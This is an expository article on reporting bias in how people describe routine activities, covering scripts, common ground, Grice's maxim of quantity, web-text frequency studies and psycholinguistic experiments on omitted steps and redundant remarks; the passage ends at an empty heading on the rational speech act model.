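# Reporting bias and unstated steps in human descriptions of routine activities

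## What people leave out when they describe a routine

People who describe an everyday activity leave out most of it. An account of a meal out or a trip to the shops covers only a few events, usually the ones that were new or troublesome. Researchers use the term reporting bias for the difference between how often something happens or is true and how often people mention it. The term comes from Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), which deals with computer programs that gather general knowledge from text. The omissions are a practical problem for such programs, since what everyone takes for granted is also what a newcomer to an activity most needs to know. The subject is older than the term and owes as much to psychology and the philosophy of language as to computing.

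### A trip to the supermarket

Suppose someone comes home and gives this account of a grocery trip: "We were out of milk, so I stopped at the supermarket. I got eggs and bread as well. The line was terrible." A listener who knows supermarkets will find nothing missing. Yet the shopper has left out at least the following:

- Unstated steps, which are actions that belong to the routine and that the shopper carried out, but that do not appear in the description. The shopper walked in, took a basket, found the right shelves, put the milk in the basket, carried everything to the checkout, paid and left.
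- Background conditions, which are facts that must hold for the routine to work and that describers assume. The shop was open. It had milk in stock, and the shopper had money.
- Norms, which are rules of conduct that people expect one another to follow and whose breach draws disapproval. The shopper joined the line at its end, took goods from the shelves and not from other people's baskets, and paid before opening the milk.

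No description could state every step, because any action can be broken into smaller ones. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) point out in *Scripts in Memory for Text* that people write "He ate his soup" without describing how he dipped the spoon, lifted it out and blew on it. Whether a step counts as missing therefore depends on the level of detail. A description of a shopping trip is missing a step if it omits taking a basket, but not if it omits closing one's fingers round the handle.

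Listeners have to supply some unstated steps to make sense of what follows. Charniak's 1975 paper *Organization and Inference in a Frame-Like System of Common Sense Knowledge*, about programs that answer questions on simple stories, includes a story in which the wheel of Jack's shopping cart sticks. Jack gets a second cart and finishes his shopping. The story leaves out that he moved his groceries to the second cart, but any reader would say that he did.

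People tend to mention a background condition only when it fails. In an example from a University of Texas at Austin course note, John goes to a restaurant and orders a big steak, but he has forgotten his wallet and has to wash dishes. If he had brought his wallet, a storyteller probably wouldn't have mentioned it.

Norms are harder to separate from steps, because a norm and a step can concern the same action. A person can report that a shopper stood in line without stating the rule that newcomers go to the back. Charniak calls the order of two actions "strict" if no other order is possible, "suggested" if another order would work but is a worse idea, and "regulatory" if the reverse is possible but illegal. Getting a basket before putting milk in it is strict, taking the basket before walking round the shelves is suggested, and paying before leaving is regulatory. Some norms are not laws,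 though. Jumping the line may break no law but will still draw complaints. A plain list of steps (basket, shelves, checkout, exit) does not show which parts of the order a person is obliged to respect.

### Scripts, common ground and the maxim of quantity

Listeners fill the gaps using a script, which is shared knowledge of the usual events, roles and order in a routine activity. Roger Schank, a computer scientist, and Robert Abelson, a psychologist, brought scripts into research on language understanding. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975), they used scripts to account for what people know about everyday situations and described SAM, a program that could apply scripts to understand text. Their book-length treatment is *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977).

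Their standard example is the restaurant. In Bower and colleagues' description, the script has roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier), props such as a menu and a bill, and entry conditions (the customer is hungry and has money). The customer enters, orders, eats and leaves in four scenes, and each action makes the next one possible. The script also includes normal results, such as the customer no longer being hungry and having less money. Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, allows the script to branch, so that a customer may order from a waiter or pick up food in a cafeteria. The branches meet again at the parts that define the activity, here eating and paying.

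Schank also says that one sign of a script is that speakers can use "the" for things in it that nobody has mentioned yet. The shopper above complained about "the line" without first saying there was one, because the word "supermarket" had already introduced it.

A speaker can rely on a script to leave things out only if the listener has it too and the speaker can count on that. Knowledge that both have and know they share is called common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the second condition with emails. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town tomorrow, both men have the information, but neither knows that the other has it. If she writes to both in one message, it becomes common ground between them.

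Common ground is either personal or communal, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Personal common ground comes from experiences that particular people have shared, and communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, such as dentists or English speakers. Knowledge of supermarkets is communal, so a shopper can leave out the checkout even when talking to a stranger. Writers are in a weaker position than speakers because they have to guess what their readers know, and readers can't interrupt to ask.

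The philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity helps explain why speakers leave out what is already common ground. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that people generally cooperate in conversation and expect each other to follow certain maxims. The maxim of quantity tells speakers to "Make your contribution as informative as is required", given the current purposes of the exchange, and "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required." Grice compares this to mending a car, where a mechanic who needs four screws expects the helper to pass four, rather than two or six. Similarly, a partner who asks why the shopper is late needs to hear about the line but not the basket.

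Grice was unsure about the half of his maxim of quantity that forbids saying too much. He wrote that saying too much might only waste time, or that a maxim of relevance might already cover it. But he also saw that extra information can mislead, because hearers look for a point in it. A shopper who added "and I paid for everything" would make their partner wonder why that needed saying. So a speaker may have reason to leave out the obvious even when there is plenty of time to say it.

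The simplest measure for studying unstated steps is the mention rate, the share of descriptions of an activity that state a given step. Bower and colleagues obtained theirs by asking students to list about twenty actions that people generally perform in a situation, then counting how many students named each action, with paraphrases treated as the same action. Suppose, with invented figures, that forty people describe a grocery trip and ten of them say that they paid. The mention rate of paying is 25%. If all forty paid, the reporting bias for that step is the difference between 100% and 25%, or 75 percentage points. Now suppose that ten of the forty also mention comparing prices, and that only those ten compared them. The mention rate is again 25%, but there is no reporting bias. Measuring reporting bias therefore requires separate data on how often people perform the step.

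### Four reasons for silence

A missing step looks the same whatever caused the omission. Software designers know this difficulty well, because they must learn from clients how a business works before they can build anything for it. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) defines tacit knowledge in that setting as what a customer has but does not pass to the analyst "for any reason". The definition is sensible for naming the problem, but the reason matters to anyone trying to draw the knowledge out, because a method that works for one kind of omission can be useless for another.

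People often leave out a step because the listener already knows it. The shopper does not mention paying because any adult will assume it, which is a simple case of the maxim of quantity. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues note in *Unpacking Tacit Knowledge for Requirements Engineering* that leaving things unstated spares people tedious detail as long as they understand the unstated part in the same way, but causes confusion when they do not. A speaker who omits a step for this reason could state it immediately, so a different audience should draw it out. If asked to explain the trip to a visitor who has never seen a supermarket, the shopper should mention the basket and the checkout.

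Changing the audience should help much less when speakers don't notice themselves performing a step. An experienced shopper may glance at the date on the milk, or open the egg carton to look for cracks, and remember neither. *The Principles of Psychology* (James, 1890) quotes the psychiatrist Henry Maudsley, who argued that without habit a man would find fastening a button as hard each time as a child does on its first try, and might spend all day dressing and undressing. Habit spares people this effort, but it also leaves them with little to report about actions that took no attention. Recovering these steps requires returning to the activity itself. The shopper can repeat the trip slowly, or someone else can watch or film it and compare what happened with the shopper's account.

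People also leave out details that nobody cares about. Suppose a shopper took the second basket in the stack because the top one was sticky. The listener does not know this and could not work it out, so common ground cannot explain the omission. The shopper may remember it perfectly well, but neither of them has any use for it, and nor would the visitor who has never seen a supermarket. A direct question should help, or a task that makes the fact useful. For example, a manager who wants to know why customers complain about the baskets would easily get the answer. But someone must first think to ask, and there are endlessly many such facts to ask about.

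Some of what people know about a routine is hard to put into words. A shopper can tell by squeezing whether an avocado is ripe, and knows how close is too close when standing behind a stranger in line, but may struggle to describe either. The usual reference is the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". Zappavigna (2007) thinks this underrates language, and that people do articulate such knowledge through grammatical patterns they use unconsciously, which an attentive interviewer can unpack. If that is right, less is unsayable than Polanyi's phrase suggests, though drawing out the rest still takes more than a simple request. Another remedy is to replace the description with a different task. The shopper can demonstrate the squeeze, or look at pictures of people in line and pick out the one who stands too close.

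*Unknown Knowns* (2011), a short paper on software requirements, gives a similar list of reasons why clients don't share what they know. Some don't realize its value, some cannot articulate it, some are unaware that they know it, and some deliberately withhold it for their own advantage. Deliberate withholding matters in a negotiation, but it probably explains little of why people don't mention shopping baskets.

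People can leave out a step for more than one reason at once. Someone who checks the eggs without noticing might not have mentioned it anyway, since nobody cares, so a recording will reveal the step but a second request for a description will not. The remedies can still serve as rough tests of why a step was left out. If the speaker mentions it when describing the routine to someone unfamiliar with it, the speaker knew about the step and was relying on common ground. If only a recording reveals it, habit is the more likely explanation.

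### Systems that learn from descriptions

A script learner is a system that infers the steps or norms of an activity from people's descriptions of it. Schank held that people form scripts from repeated experience, and that someone who has never been to a football game has no script with which to follow one. A program that reads text has no such experience. *Detecting Everyday Scenarios in Narrative Texts* (2019) sorts the attempts to give programs this knowledge into three lines of work. Early researchers wrote scripts by hand. Others have paid crowdworkers for event sequence descriptions, which are short lists of the steps of an activity, each written by one person. Still others extract scripts from large collections of existing text, such as news stories, web articles and how-to sites. All three methods give the program only what people chose to write down.

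The same paper includes a blogger's account of a meal in Hong Kong. One restaurant was full, so the party chose another. The blogger describes the tripe, the thousand-year-old egg and the calamari dish by dish, but never mentions a waiter, a menu or a bill, or anyone sitting down or ordering. The blogger wrote for people who already know what happens in restaurants and can fill in these details, but a script learner is meant to learn them from the passage.

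Even a complete list of steps would leave out what the steps are for. In another of Charniak's stories, Jack picks up a packet of gum at the checkout and puts it on the counter with the rest of his shopping. Anyone who knows that a cart is for carrying things around the shop can see why he didn't put the gum in his cart first. A program that has only the rule "put each item in the cart" cannot explain this, so Charniak wrote the cart's purpose into the program's knowledge himself. A script learner would have to get it from shoppers' descriptions, and shoppers seldom have reason to explain what a cart is for.

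## What large text collections mention and what they pass over

Gordon and Van Durme compared how often people write about things with how common those things are. They were challenging an assumption that many systems rely on to gather knowledge from text, that the more often people write something, the more likely it is to be true or typical. This is a stronger assumption than the expectation that a program that reads enough text will eventually find an explanation of something obvious, such as what a shopping cart is for.

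### Counts from a trillion words

One set of counts came from Google's Web 1T collection, which lists how often short sequences of words occur in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The other set came from Knext, a program that parses sentences and strips out the particulars. Given a sentence about one woman's tired eyes, for example, Knext would output the general claim that a person may have eyes. Its knowledge base held 73 million different claims drawn from books, Wikipedia, weblogs and other sources.

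| Expression | Occurrences in web text | Times Knext learned the claim |
|---|---|---|
| his/her/my/your eye(s) | 18,455,030 | 934,721 |
| his/her/my/your spleen | 47,216 | 1,568 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 14 |

People on the web write about eyes roughly 390 times as often as spleens, though nearly everyone has a spleen. Everyone breathes all day and very few people commit murder, yet "murdered" is almost four times as common as "breathed". "Was late" outnumbers "was on time" by about 15 to one.

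The Knext column shows more claims about breathing than about murder. Gordon and Van Durme attribute such differences at least partly to filtering, since Knext discards a claim about murder if the sentence names no victim. The result for this pair therefore depends on what the program counts as a mention. Claims that Knext found more often were also not much more reliable. In an earlier evaluation of 480 Knext claims, judges preferred those found at least twice to those found once, but further repetitions made little difference.

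Gordon and Van Durme compared mentions of crashes in web text with official figures. In the United States in 2006, cars crashed about once every 388,000 miles, motorcycles once every 122,000 and airplanes once every 80 million. There were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, counting any event that damaged the plane. Yet web text contains 603,933 mentions of plane crashes or accidents and only 269,158 of motorcycle crashes or accidents. The comparison is inexact because web pages can describe crashes from any country or year, and thousands of pages can describe the same crash. But these mismatches are small compared with a ratio of more than a thousand motorcycle crashes to each plane crash.

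People also write more about success than failure. "Won the race" is over six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Selective reporting can also affect knowledge that people enter by hand. Cyc, a large collection of general knowledge built by engineers, once produced the conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that period.

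### Obviousness and interest

Gordon and Van Durme offer five hypotheses about what people mention. Two of them concern obviousness:

- The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the main point of what they say. Nobody says "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because owning the book follows from paying. People do say that a car was totalled in a crash, since the damage could have been slight.
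- Some knowledge is so basic that people don't state it in text at all, such as that an object can't be in two places at once or that walking involves moving one's legs. People may be born with such knowledge, or learn it by handling things before they can talk.

Another two concern interest:

- People mention what they value even when it is unsurprising. A report on a forest fire will cover the homes destroyed and the people killed, but probably not the chipmunks.
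- People pass over even unusual facts if they are trivial. A scratch on the left bicep may be rarer than a pregnancy, but it is seldom worth reporting.

The fifth hypothesis is that reporting bias varies by genre. For instance, sports pages over-report sporting events compared with crimes. Genre probably affects which facts readers find obvious and which they find interesting, since it determines who the readers are and what they want to know.

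Obviousness can make people less likely to mention something, while interest can make them more likely to. Brown hair is so common that it should hardly need mentioning, but people mention it because they care about appearance. In the web counts, "brown hair" appears 594,997 times and "red hair" 382,989 times. Red hair is still mentioned far more often than would be expected from how few people have it.

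Similarly, a shopper on a tight budget might mention the total every week, even when it is predictable. None of the five hypotheses covers steps that people omit out of habit or because they can't put them into words.

### Traces of the unsaid

People rely on obvious facts even when they don't state them, and the way they phrase other things can reveal those facts. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that programs look for sentences that reveal facts in this way.

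Some sentences contain a presupposition, a belief that the speaker expects others to share. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. "I forgot the money to buy groceries" reports a mishap, but it also shows that people use money to buy things. "My basket got so heavy that I had to switch arms" shows that the shopper took a basket and carried it.

Writers can also imply what usually happens by mentioning an exception. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that a dropped glass often does break. If a shopper writes, "I got to the checkout but didn't have to pay, because I had a voucher," a program could infer that people who reach a checkout normally pay. Similarly, "I hadn't slept in days" suggests that people normally sleep at least once a day.

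Denials can also reveal what is usual, because speakers rarely bother to deny something that nobody would expect. "The tree had no branches" suggests that trees usually have them, and "There were no baskets by the door" suggests that shops usually put baskets there. Indirect denials may be less useful. If a text says that Molly handed someone "a blue pencil", a program can infer that pencils are probably not always blue, but not what color they usually are.

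Gordon and Schubert (2011) had already tried to automate part of this in *Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences*. Their program searched parsed sentences for eight patterns built around cues such as "but didn't" and "hoping to". It removed names and incidental details, then rewrote the rest as an if-then rule. When "but" signaled an unmet expectation, the program reversed the outcome. For example, it turned a sentence about a ship that ran out its guns but did not fire into the rule that if a ship runs out its guns, it may fire.

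However, "but" does not always signal a disappointed expectation. "He is very clever but eccentric" contrasts a good quality with a bad one and does not imply that clever people are seldom eccentric. The program therefore checked a list of positive and negative words, and left the second half unchanged if one quality was positive and the other negative.

Two judges rated 100 rules that the program had drawn from personal stories on weblogs, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Their average ratings were 1.84 and 2.45, and the correlation between their ratings was only 0.55. Both gave the best rating to the rule that a person who texts a man may get a reply. An example of a bad rule was that a girl who sits down in a common room may hope to avoid pointless conversations, which might have been true of one girl on one occasion but is not general knowledge.

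Such mistakes are hard to filter out by checking for repetition, because the same pair of events seldom appears twice in these patterns. Gordon and Schubert give the example "Went up to the door but didn't knock on it", and say that a program is unlikely to find several sentences linking those two actions.

Another of their sentences comes close to expressing a norm. A man stands before a woman in the doorway, "evidently expecting to be invited in", and the program derives the rule that a man who does this may expect an invitation. The rule doesn't include whether she would be rude not to invite him, which a newcomer to the custom would need to know.

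Most of these traces of routine steps appear only when something goes wrong. They can reveal habits that people don't notice. A shopper who never reports checking the eggs may still write, "I forgot to check the eggs, and two were broken." But a step that hardly ever fails, or that fails without consequences, will leave few such traces. The traces also give little idea of how common a step is, so Gordon and Schubert state in their rules only that something "may" happen.

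### Checking the counts against the world

Gordon and Van Durme had few real-world frequencies to compare with their counts. Apart from the crash figures, they rely mostly on common knowledge. This works for breathing and murder but less well for punctuality, because nobody knows how often people are late. Writers can also report punctuality in other words, such as "she arrived at nine".

Word counts are also an imprecise measure of how often people mention an action. In the web text, "inhaled" is almost six times as common as "exhaled", even though people do both equally often. But the count for "inhaled" includes phrases such as "inhaled steroids", which refer to a drug rather than a breath. The count for "breathed" leaves out "breathe" and "breathing".

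Deaths provide a firmer comparison because official statistics record them by cause. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage of those causes by the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of these deaths but only 7% of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. The three outlets differed little, despite their different politics.

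These figures also depend on the keywords used. Acisu (2025), in the methodology note for the same article, explains that the team counted articles in which the keywords appeared more than once, and excluded golf from the search for "stroke". The search for terrorism included articles about terrorism in conflicts anywhere in the world, while the 16 deaths were all in the United States, so the estimate that terrorism got over 18,000 times its share of coverage is probably too high. The choice of keywords is less likely to explain the small share of coverage for heart disease, because its keywords included "high blood pressure" and "cardiologist", which should have inflated the count.

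A longer study by Calvin Isch found a similar pattern. It covered 14 risks and 823,406 articles from 1999 to 2020, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. Isch's *Death in the news* reports one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and one for every three homicides. Changes in the number of deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage.

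News is an extreme genre, though, because it favors what is new. Our World in Data notes that heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day, so a headline about it would never change. Leaving out those deaths is quite different from leaving out the basket when describing a shopping trip.

Studies of color come closer to the shopper's kind of omission. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colors. They then counted how often a color word came directly before each object's name in Google's collection of text from books. Writers mentioned color least often for the objects whose color readers could most easily guess. A color word came before the name in an average of 5.6 out of every 100 mentions of objects with one typical color, such as carrots, compared with 9.7 for objects with a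 few typical colors, such as apples, and 20.3 for objects that can be any color, such as shirts.

When writers do mention the color of a familiar object, it is often an unusual one. "Green banana" is more than four times as common in the book collection as "yellow banana". For objects with one typical color, the most frequent color word in the books matched the crowdworkers' top choice only 44% of the time. Paik and colleagues asked people about colors directly, which avoided a problem in an earlier study by Shwartz and Choi. That study took its "true" colors from Wikipedia, where the same bias affects the text.

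Everyday speech shows a similar pattern. Bergey (2023), in *Remarkable Features*, drew pairs such as "purple carrot" from recordings of parents with their children and of adults talking to each other. Crowdworkers rated 4,779 of these pairs on a seven-point scale by how often the description is true of the thing. The average rating was almost a full point below "about half the time" in both settings, whereas typical features would dominate if people mentioned features as often as they encountered them. Even parents of 14-month-olds mostly mentioned atypical features, although children that young can hardly know what is typical. *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world*, a preprint on the same research, adds that parents of very young children mention typical features slightly more often than parents of older children do.

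Some of this gap would appear without any reporting bias. No color is typical of shirts, so "red shirt" will get a low rating no matter how speakers choose their words. But this can't explain why people mention a carrot's color when it is purple but seldom when it is orange.

*Augur* (2016) describes a system that learns about human behavior from a large collection of modern fiction, including links between eating and cutlery, plates and napkins. Mundane patterns are far more common than dramatic ones in those stories. This suggests that a script learner could learn more about routines from novels than from newspapers, but it does not rule out reporting bias in fiction, because mundane events are also far more common in life.

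None of these studies measures how often people mention the steps of one activity. "Paid" turns up in text about wages, debts and compliments, so its total count is almost useless for estimating how often people mention paying when they describe a grocery trip. The order of steps may be harder still to recover from ordinary text. Even among image captions, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that only 0.2% could help a program learn about relations in time, such as "before an exam".

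Gordon and Van Durme suggest that video could supply some of what text leaves out. They note that someone who writes "John entered the room" is unlikely to add "He blinked. He breathed." But a program might recognize many such everyday actions in video of him.

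## Experiments on speakers who omit the obvious and listeners who hear it stated

Researchers who count words in text rarely know what the writer saw. Experimenters can choose an event, show it to someone and check that person's description against it. They can also control what the listener knows and test how listeners react when a speaker says something obvious.

### Usual and unusual instruments

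Many of these experiments concern instruments, the tools people use to carry out an action. English grammar doesn't require a sentence to name the instrument. "Adolph stabbed the man" is a complete sentence, and most listeners will assume that Adolph used a knife.

In *Adapting Production to Comprehension* (1987), Brown and Dell had people retell stories in which a character used either a usual instrument, such as a knife for a stabbing, or an unusual one, such as an icepick. The retellers named the unusual instruments more often. Brown and Dell suggested that speakers may do this without thinking about the particular listener. They may instead make "generic" adjustments that would help anyone, since any listener could guess the knife but not the icepick.

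The listeners in that study were confederates of the experimenters and heard the same stories over and over. Speakers may see little point in tailoring a story to someone who plainly knows it. Lockridge and Brennan (2002), in *Addressees' needs influence speakers' early syntactic choices*, therefore used real listeners who were new to the stories. Only some of these listeners had a picture showing the action and the instrument. When the listener had no picture, speakers were more likely to name an unusual instrument, to name it in the same clause as the verb, and to introduce it as something new ("an icepick" rather than "the icepick"). So speakers can take account of a particular listener's knowledge early in planning a sentence.

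In *Are children flexible speakers?*, Grigoroglou and Papafragou (2016) measured how often speakers name usual and unusual instruments. They filmed a man performing twelve actions, each with both kinds of instrument, such as watering plants with a watering can and with a hat. Twenty-four adults and twenty-four children aged four and five watched the clips and described each one to a listener, who either watched too or sat behind a barrier. The adults named the unusual instruments in 87% of their descriptions and the usual ones in 22%.

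The instrument was on the screen every time, so the reporting bias is the gap between the mention rate and 100%. That gap is 13 percentage points for unusual instruments and 78 for usual ones. Even the usual instruments were not completely predictable. When a separate group of adults said what people use for these actions, 73% of their answers named the instrument that the experimenters had chosen as typical.

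In a second experiment, thirty adults saw pairs of pictures that differed only in the instrument, such as a woman sweeping with a broom and the same woman sweeping with a tree branch. One picture had a red circle round it, and the adults had to tell the listener what the woman in the circle was doing. They named the unusual instruments 93% of the time and the usual ones 88% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. Adults can evidently mention a usual instrument when it helps the listener tell two pictures apart. This does not prove that adults in the first experiment thought of the watering can and chose to leave it out, because showing a branch beside a broom draws attention to the broom.

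The contrast may not remove the effect of unusualness entirely. In a later version of the task, reported in *Interactive Contexts Increase Informativeness in Children's Referential Communication* (2019), Grigoroglou and Papafragou found that both adults and children still named unusual instruments more often than usual ones. In both versions, adults named the instrument in most descriptions when it distinguished the pictures.

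People also favor mentioning unusual instruments outside experiments. In *Tell it like it (usually) is(n't)*, Kapron-King, Fletcher and colleagues searched four months of comments on the discussion site Reddit for people doing something "with" or "without" an instrument. They kept 499 combinations of verb, object and instrument, and 206 people rated how typical each instrument was on a scale from 1 to 11. Instruments that commenters said were present had an average rating of 6.6, and those they said were absent averaged 7.4. For example, commenters who mentioned a spoon when writing about chili always said that someone was eating without one, while those who mentioned a spoon when writing about spaghetti always said that someone was using it.

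The gap of 0.8 points is small compared with the laboratory gap. One reason may be that the films used instruments chosen to be bizarre, whereas Reddit users also mention many ordinary ones. Even toothpaste, with a typicality rating of 10.3, was described as present in 40% of the comments that mentioned it in connection with brushing teeth. The direction of the result still supports Gordon and Van Durme's suggestion that programs should look for denials.

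### Whom the omission serves

These results don't show why speakers omit the usual instrument. Speakers might track what the particular listener knows, or follow a rule of thumb about what people in general can guess. Or they might say whatever comes to mind most easily, in which case any benefit to the listener is a by-product. Speakers adjust both to a typical member of their community and to the changing needs of the person they are talking to, according to Do, Papafragou and Trueswell (2022).

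Good evidence shows that adults respond to the particular listener. In the experiment with the filmed actions, adults named the instrument in 64% of descriptions when the listener was behind the barrier and in 47% when the listener could see the film. Galati and Brennan (2010) found that speakers shorten a retold story less for a new listener than for one who has heard it before. Practice makes a story easier to tell and might lead a speaker to shorten it for anyone, so practice alone cannot explain this difference between listeners.

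Other results fit the rule of thumb better. In the experiment with pairs of pictures, some listeners could see the red circle and didn't need a description, but adults named the instrument just as readily for them as for listeners who couldn't see it. The adults seem to have described the picture well enough for anyone to identify it, without checking whether the listener had already identified it. In the film experiment, too, unusualness changed the mention rate by 65 percentage points, while the listener's view changed it by only 17. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a hat used as a watering can is an extreme case and the listener was again a confederate.

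The children named unusual instruments in 36% of their descriptions and usual ones in 6%, but whether the listener could see the film made no reliable difference. A four-year-old may mention the hat because it is funny, without considering what the listener could guess. If so, adults might mention it for the same reason, and the difference between 87% and 22% would not show any consideration for listeners. *Speaker-centred syntax in dialogue* gives this view some support. In two experiments, speakers put things they already knew about early in their sentences whether or not the listener knew about them, even when the listener could interact freely. But that study concerns word order, and speakers could order their words for their own convenience while still choosing what to mention for the listener's sake.

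Children did better when the listener took part. Grigoroglou and Papafragou turned the picture task into a guessing game, in which the listener asked "Which one is it?" and placed a sticker beside the picture she thought was right. In preliminary results from this game, both children and adults named the instrument more often when the listener could not see the target. The children could therefore take account of a listener's needs, but only when the situation made those needs obvious.

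The experiments suggest that adults decide what to leave out by starting from what anyone could guess, then adjust only partly to their listener. A shopper asked to describe a shopping trip for an imaginary visitor who has never seen a supermarket may therefore still omit obvious steps. A real visitor who keeps asking questions should draw out more of them.

### Readers who remember what the text left out

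Bower, Black and Turner, who had students list the usual steps of routines, also tested whether readers fill in missing steps without being asked to. Readers often did, and later had trouble remembering which steps the text had stated.

For one experiment, Bower and colleagues wrote short stories that each included only some of the actions in a script. In one, John checks in with the doctor's receptionist and looks through some magazines, but the story doesn't mention that he arrived at the office or went in. Eighteen students read 18 such stories. Twenty minutes later they wrote down what they remembered of each, as close to word for word as they could. When students had read only one story based on a script, 19% of the actions they wrote down belonged to the script but were missing from the story.

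Reading a related story increased the confusion. Some students read about Bill's visit to the dentist as well as John's visit to the doctor. Unstated actions made up 31% of recall when students had read two stories based on the same script, and 28% when they had read three. It seems that readers can remember a step stated in one story as part of another.

A further 45 students took a recognition test. They rated sentences from 1, "very sure I did not read this sentence", to 7, "very sure I did read it". Sentences from the stories averaged 5.46, unstated script actions averaged 3.91, and false but plausible sentences, such as ones that paired an action with the wrong person, averaged 1.71. A rating of 3.91 is almost at the middle of the scale, so readers of a single story were unsure whether they had read the unstated actions. After three related stories, the average for unstated actions rose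 to 4.81, which is closer to a false memory.

Bower and colleagues explain this with their partial copy model, in which a reader stores the story's sentences and also activates the general script in memory, including the steps that the story omits. The stored sentences fade. When the reader can no longer find a sentence in memory, they check how active the corresponding step of the script is, and an active step feels familiar whatever activated it. Reading a related story activates many of the same steps, which makes mistakes more likely. *Memory for scripts in young and older adults* describes this model alongside Schank and Abelson's account, in which memory holds a pointer to the script and tags for the actions that depart from it. The paper also notes that several other studies have found that people recall or recognize typical actions that they never read.

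People remember departures from a script better than its routine actions. In another of Bower and colleagues' experiments, 24 students read longer stories that included interruptions, such as a customer who cannot read the French menu. About ten minutes after reading, they recalled 53% of the interruptions, 38% of the routine actions, and 32% of the irrelevant details, such as the style of print on a menu.

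This adds a possible cause of omission unrelated to the listener. Someone who describes last week's shopping from memory may remember little besides the terrible line. Memory could also have contributed to Brown and Dell's result, since their speakers were retelling stories. It is a less likely explanation for omissions in the descriptions of filmed actions, because people gave those as soon as each clip ended.

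### "He paid the cashier!"

Grice suggested that hearers look for a point in information they did not need. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, tested this in three experiments with 700 participants each. They were looking for what they call an atypicality inference, in which the listener concludes that an event is less usual for this person than for others, because otherwise the speaker would not have mentioned it.

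The experimenters wrote 24 short stories about routine activities. In one, John often goes to the grocery store round the corner. He comes home with groceries and talks to his roommate Susan, who then tells their other roommate, Peter, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Participants answered the question "How often do you think John usually pays the cashier, when going shopping?" on a sliding scale from "Never" to "Always", which the experimenters converted to numbers from 0 to 100.

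The experimenters ended some of the stories before Susan spoke, to find out what people believed without the remark. In other versions, Susan mentioned something less predictable, such as John getting apples. No participant rated the same story both with and without the remark, so nobody could adjust an earlier answer. The three experiments differed only in whether the remark had an exclamation mark, came after the words "Oh yeah, and", or was a plain statement.

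The table gives averages across all 24 stories, with the wording of the grocery story as an example.

| Remark | Average rating without the remark | Average rating with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 |
| "He got some apples!" | 40.8 | 42.5 |
| "Oh yeah, and he got some apples." | 40.3 | 43.2 |
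| "He got some apples." | 41.1 | 46.5 |

Hearing that John had done the obvious thing made people think he did it less often. The exclamation mark lowered their average estimate by 13.4 points and "Oh yeah, and" lowered it by 10.9, but the difference between the two could easily be chance. The plain statement lowered the estimate by 5.3 points, reliably less than the two emphatic versions did but still more than chance would explain.

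Readers probably weren't just taking the exclamation mark as a sign of surprise, because "He got some apples!" did not lower the ratings. "Oh yeah, and" also had much the same effect as the exclamation mark, although it doesn't express surprise. In other versions of the story, John is usually broke and often doesn't pay, so saying that he had paid was informative. In those versions, saying so hardly changed the ratings. With the exclamation mark, the average went from 48.0 to 45.7.

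The more usual people considered an action at first, the more a mention of it tended to lower their rating. Mentioning an unusual action tended to raise the rating, since it showed that the person did it at least sometimes.

An average drop of 13 points could come from everyone becoming slightly less sure of John, or from some people changing their minds a lot. Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023) looked into this by asking people to explain their ratings. Their paper, *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, reports that low ratings mostly reflected the expected inference, though occasionally someone seemed to think of it and then reject it. One participant reasoned that Mary would be tired after her interviews and would not go to a restaurant just for a drink.

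Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, analyzed 1,056 of these responses from 193 people. Half the responses showed the inference, 43.3% showed no sign of it, and in 6.7% the person considered but rejected it. The rate varied from about 15% for one story to 71% for another. People who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning drew the inference more often. In Liu and Demberg's model, readers first take the remark literally and find it pointless. They then search for an explanation, but some give up before finding one and keep their ordinary belief about how often people eat in restaurants.

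The same inference appears in a larger set of events beyond these stories. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 858 situations, each with one follow-up that people had judged likely and one they had judged unlikely. In one dialogue, a speaker says that Anahita thanked her boss and adds, "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" Three things helped to predict how people judged such events: how usual the event is, whether the speaker emphasizes it, and whether the inference reveals something unflattering, such as that Anahita seldom means her thanks.

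Chi and colleagues also found that writers can misjudge what others find obvious. They tested 24 pairs of events from Kravtchenko and Demberg's pilot study, each meant to contain one likely and one unlikely event. Only 17 pairs met the standard, which required at least two of three raters to agree on both events.

All these experiments made the inference easy to draw. Kravtchenko and Demberg chose activities that can go ahead without the step in question, and they asked directly how often John pays. A reader who met the same sentence in a novel, with no question to answer, might well read on without drawing the inference.

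### The rational speech act model

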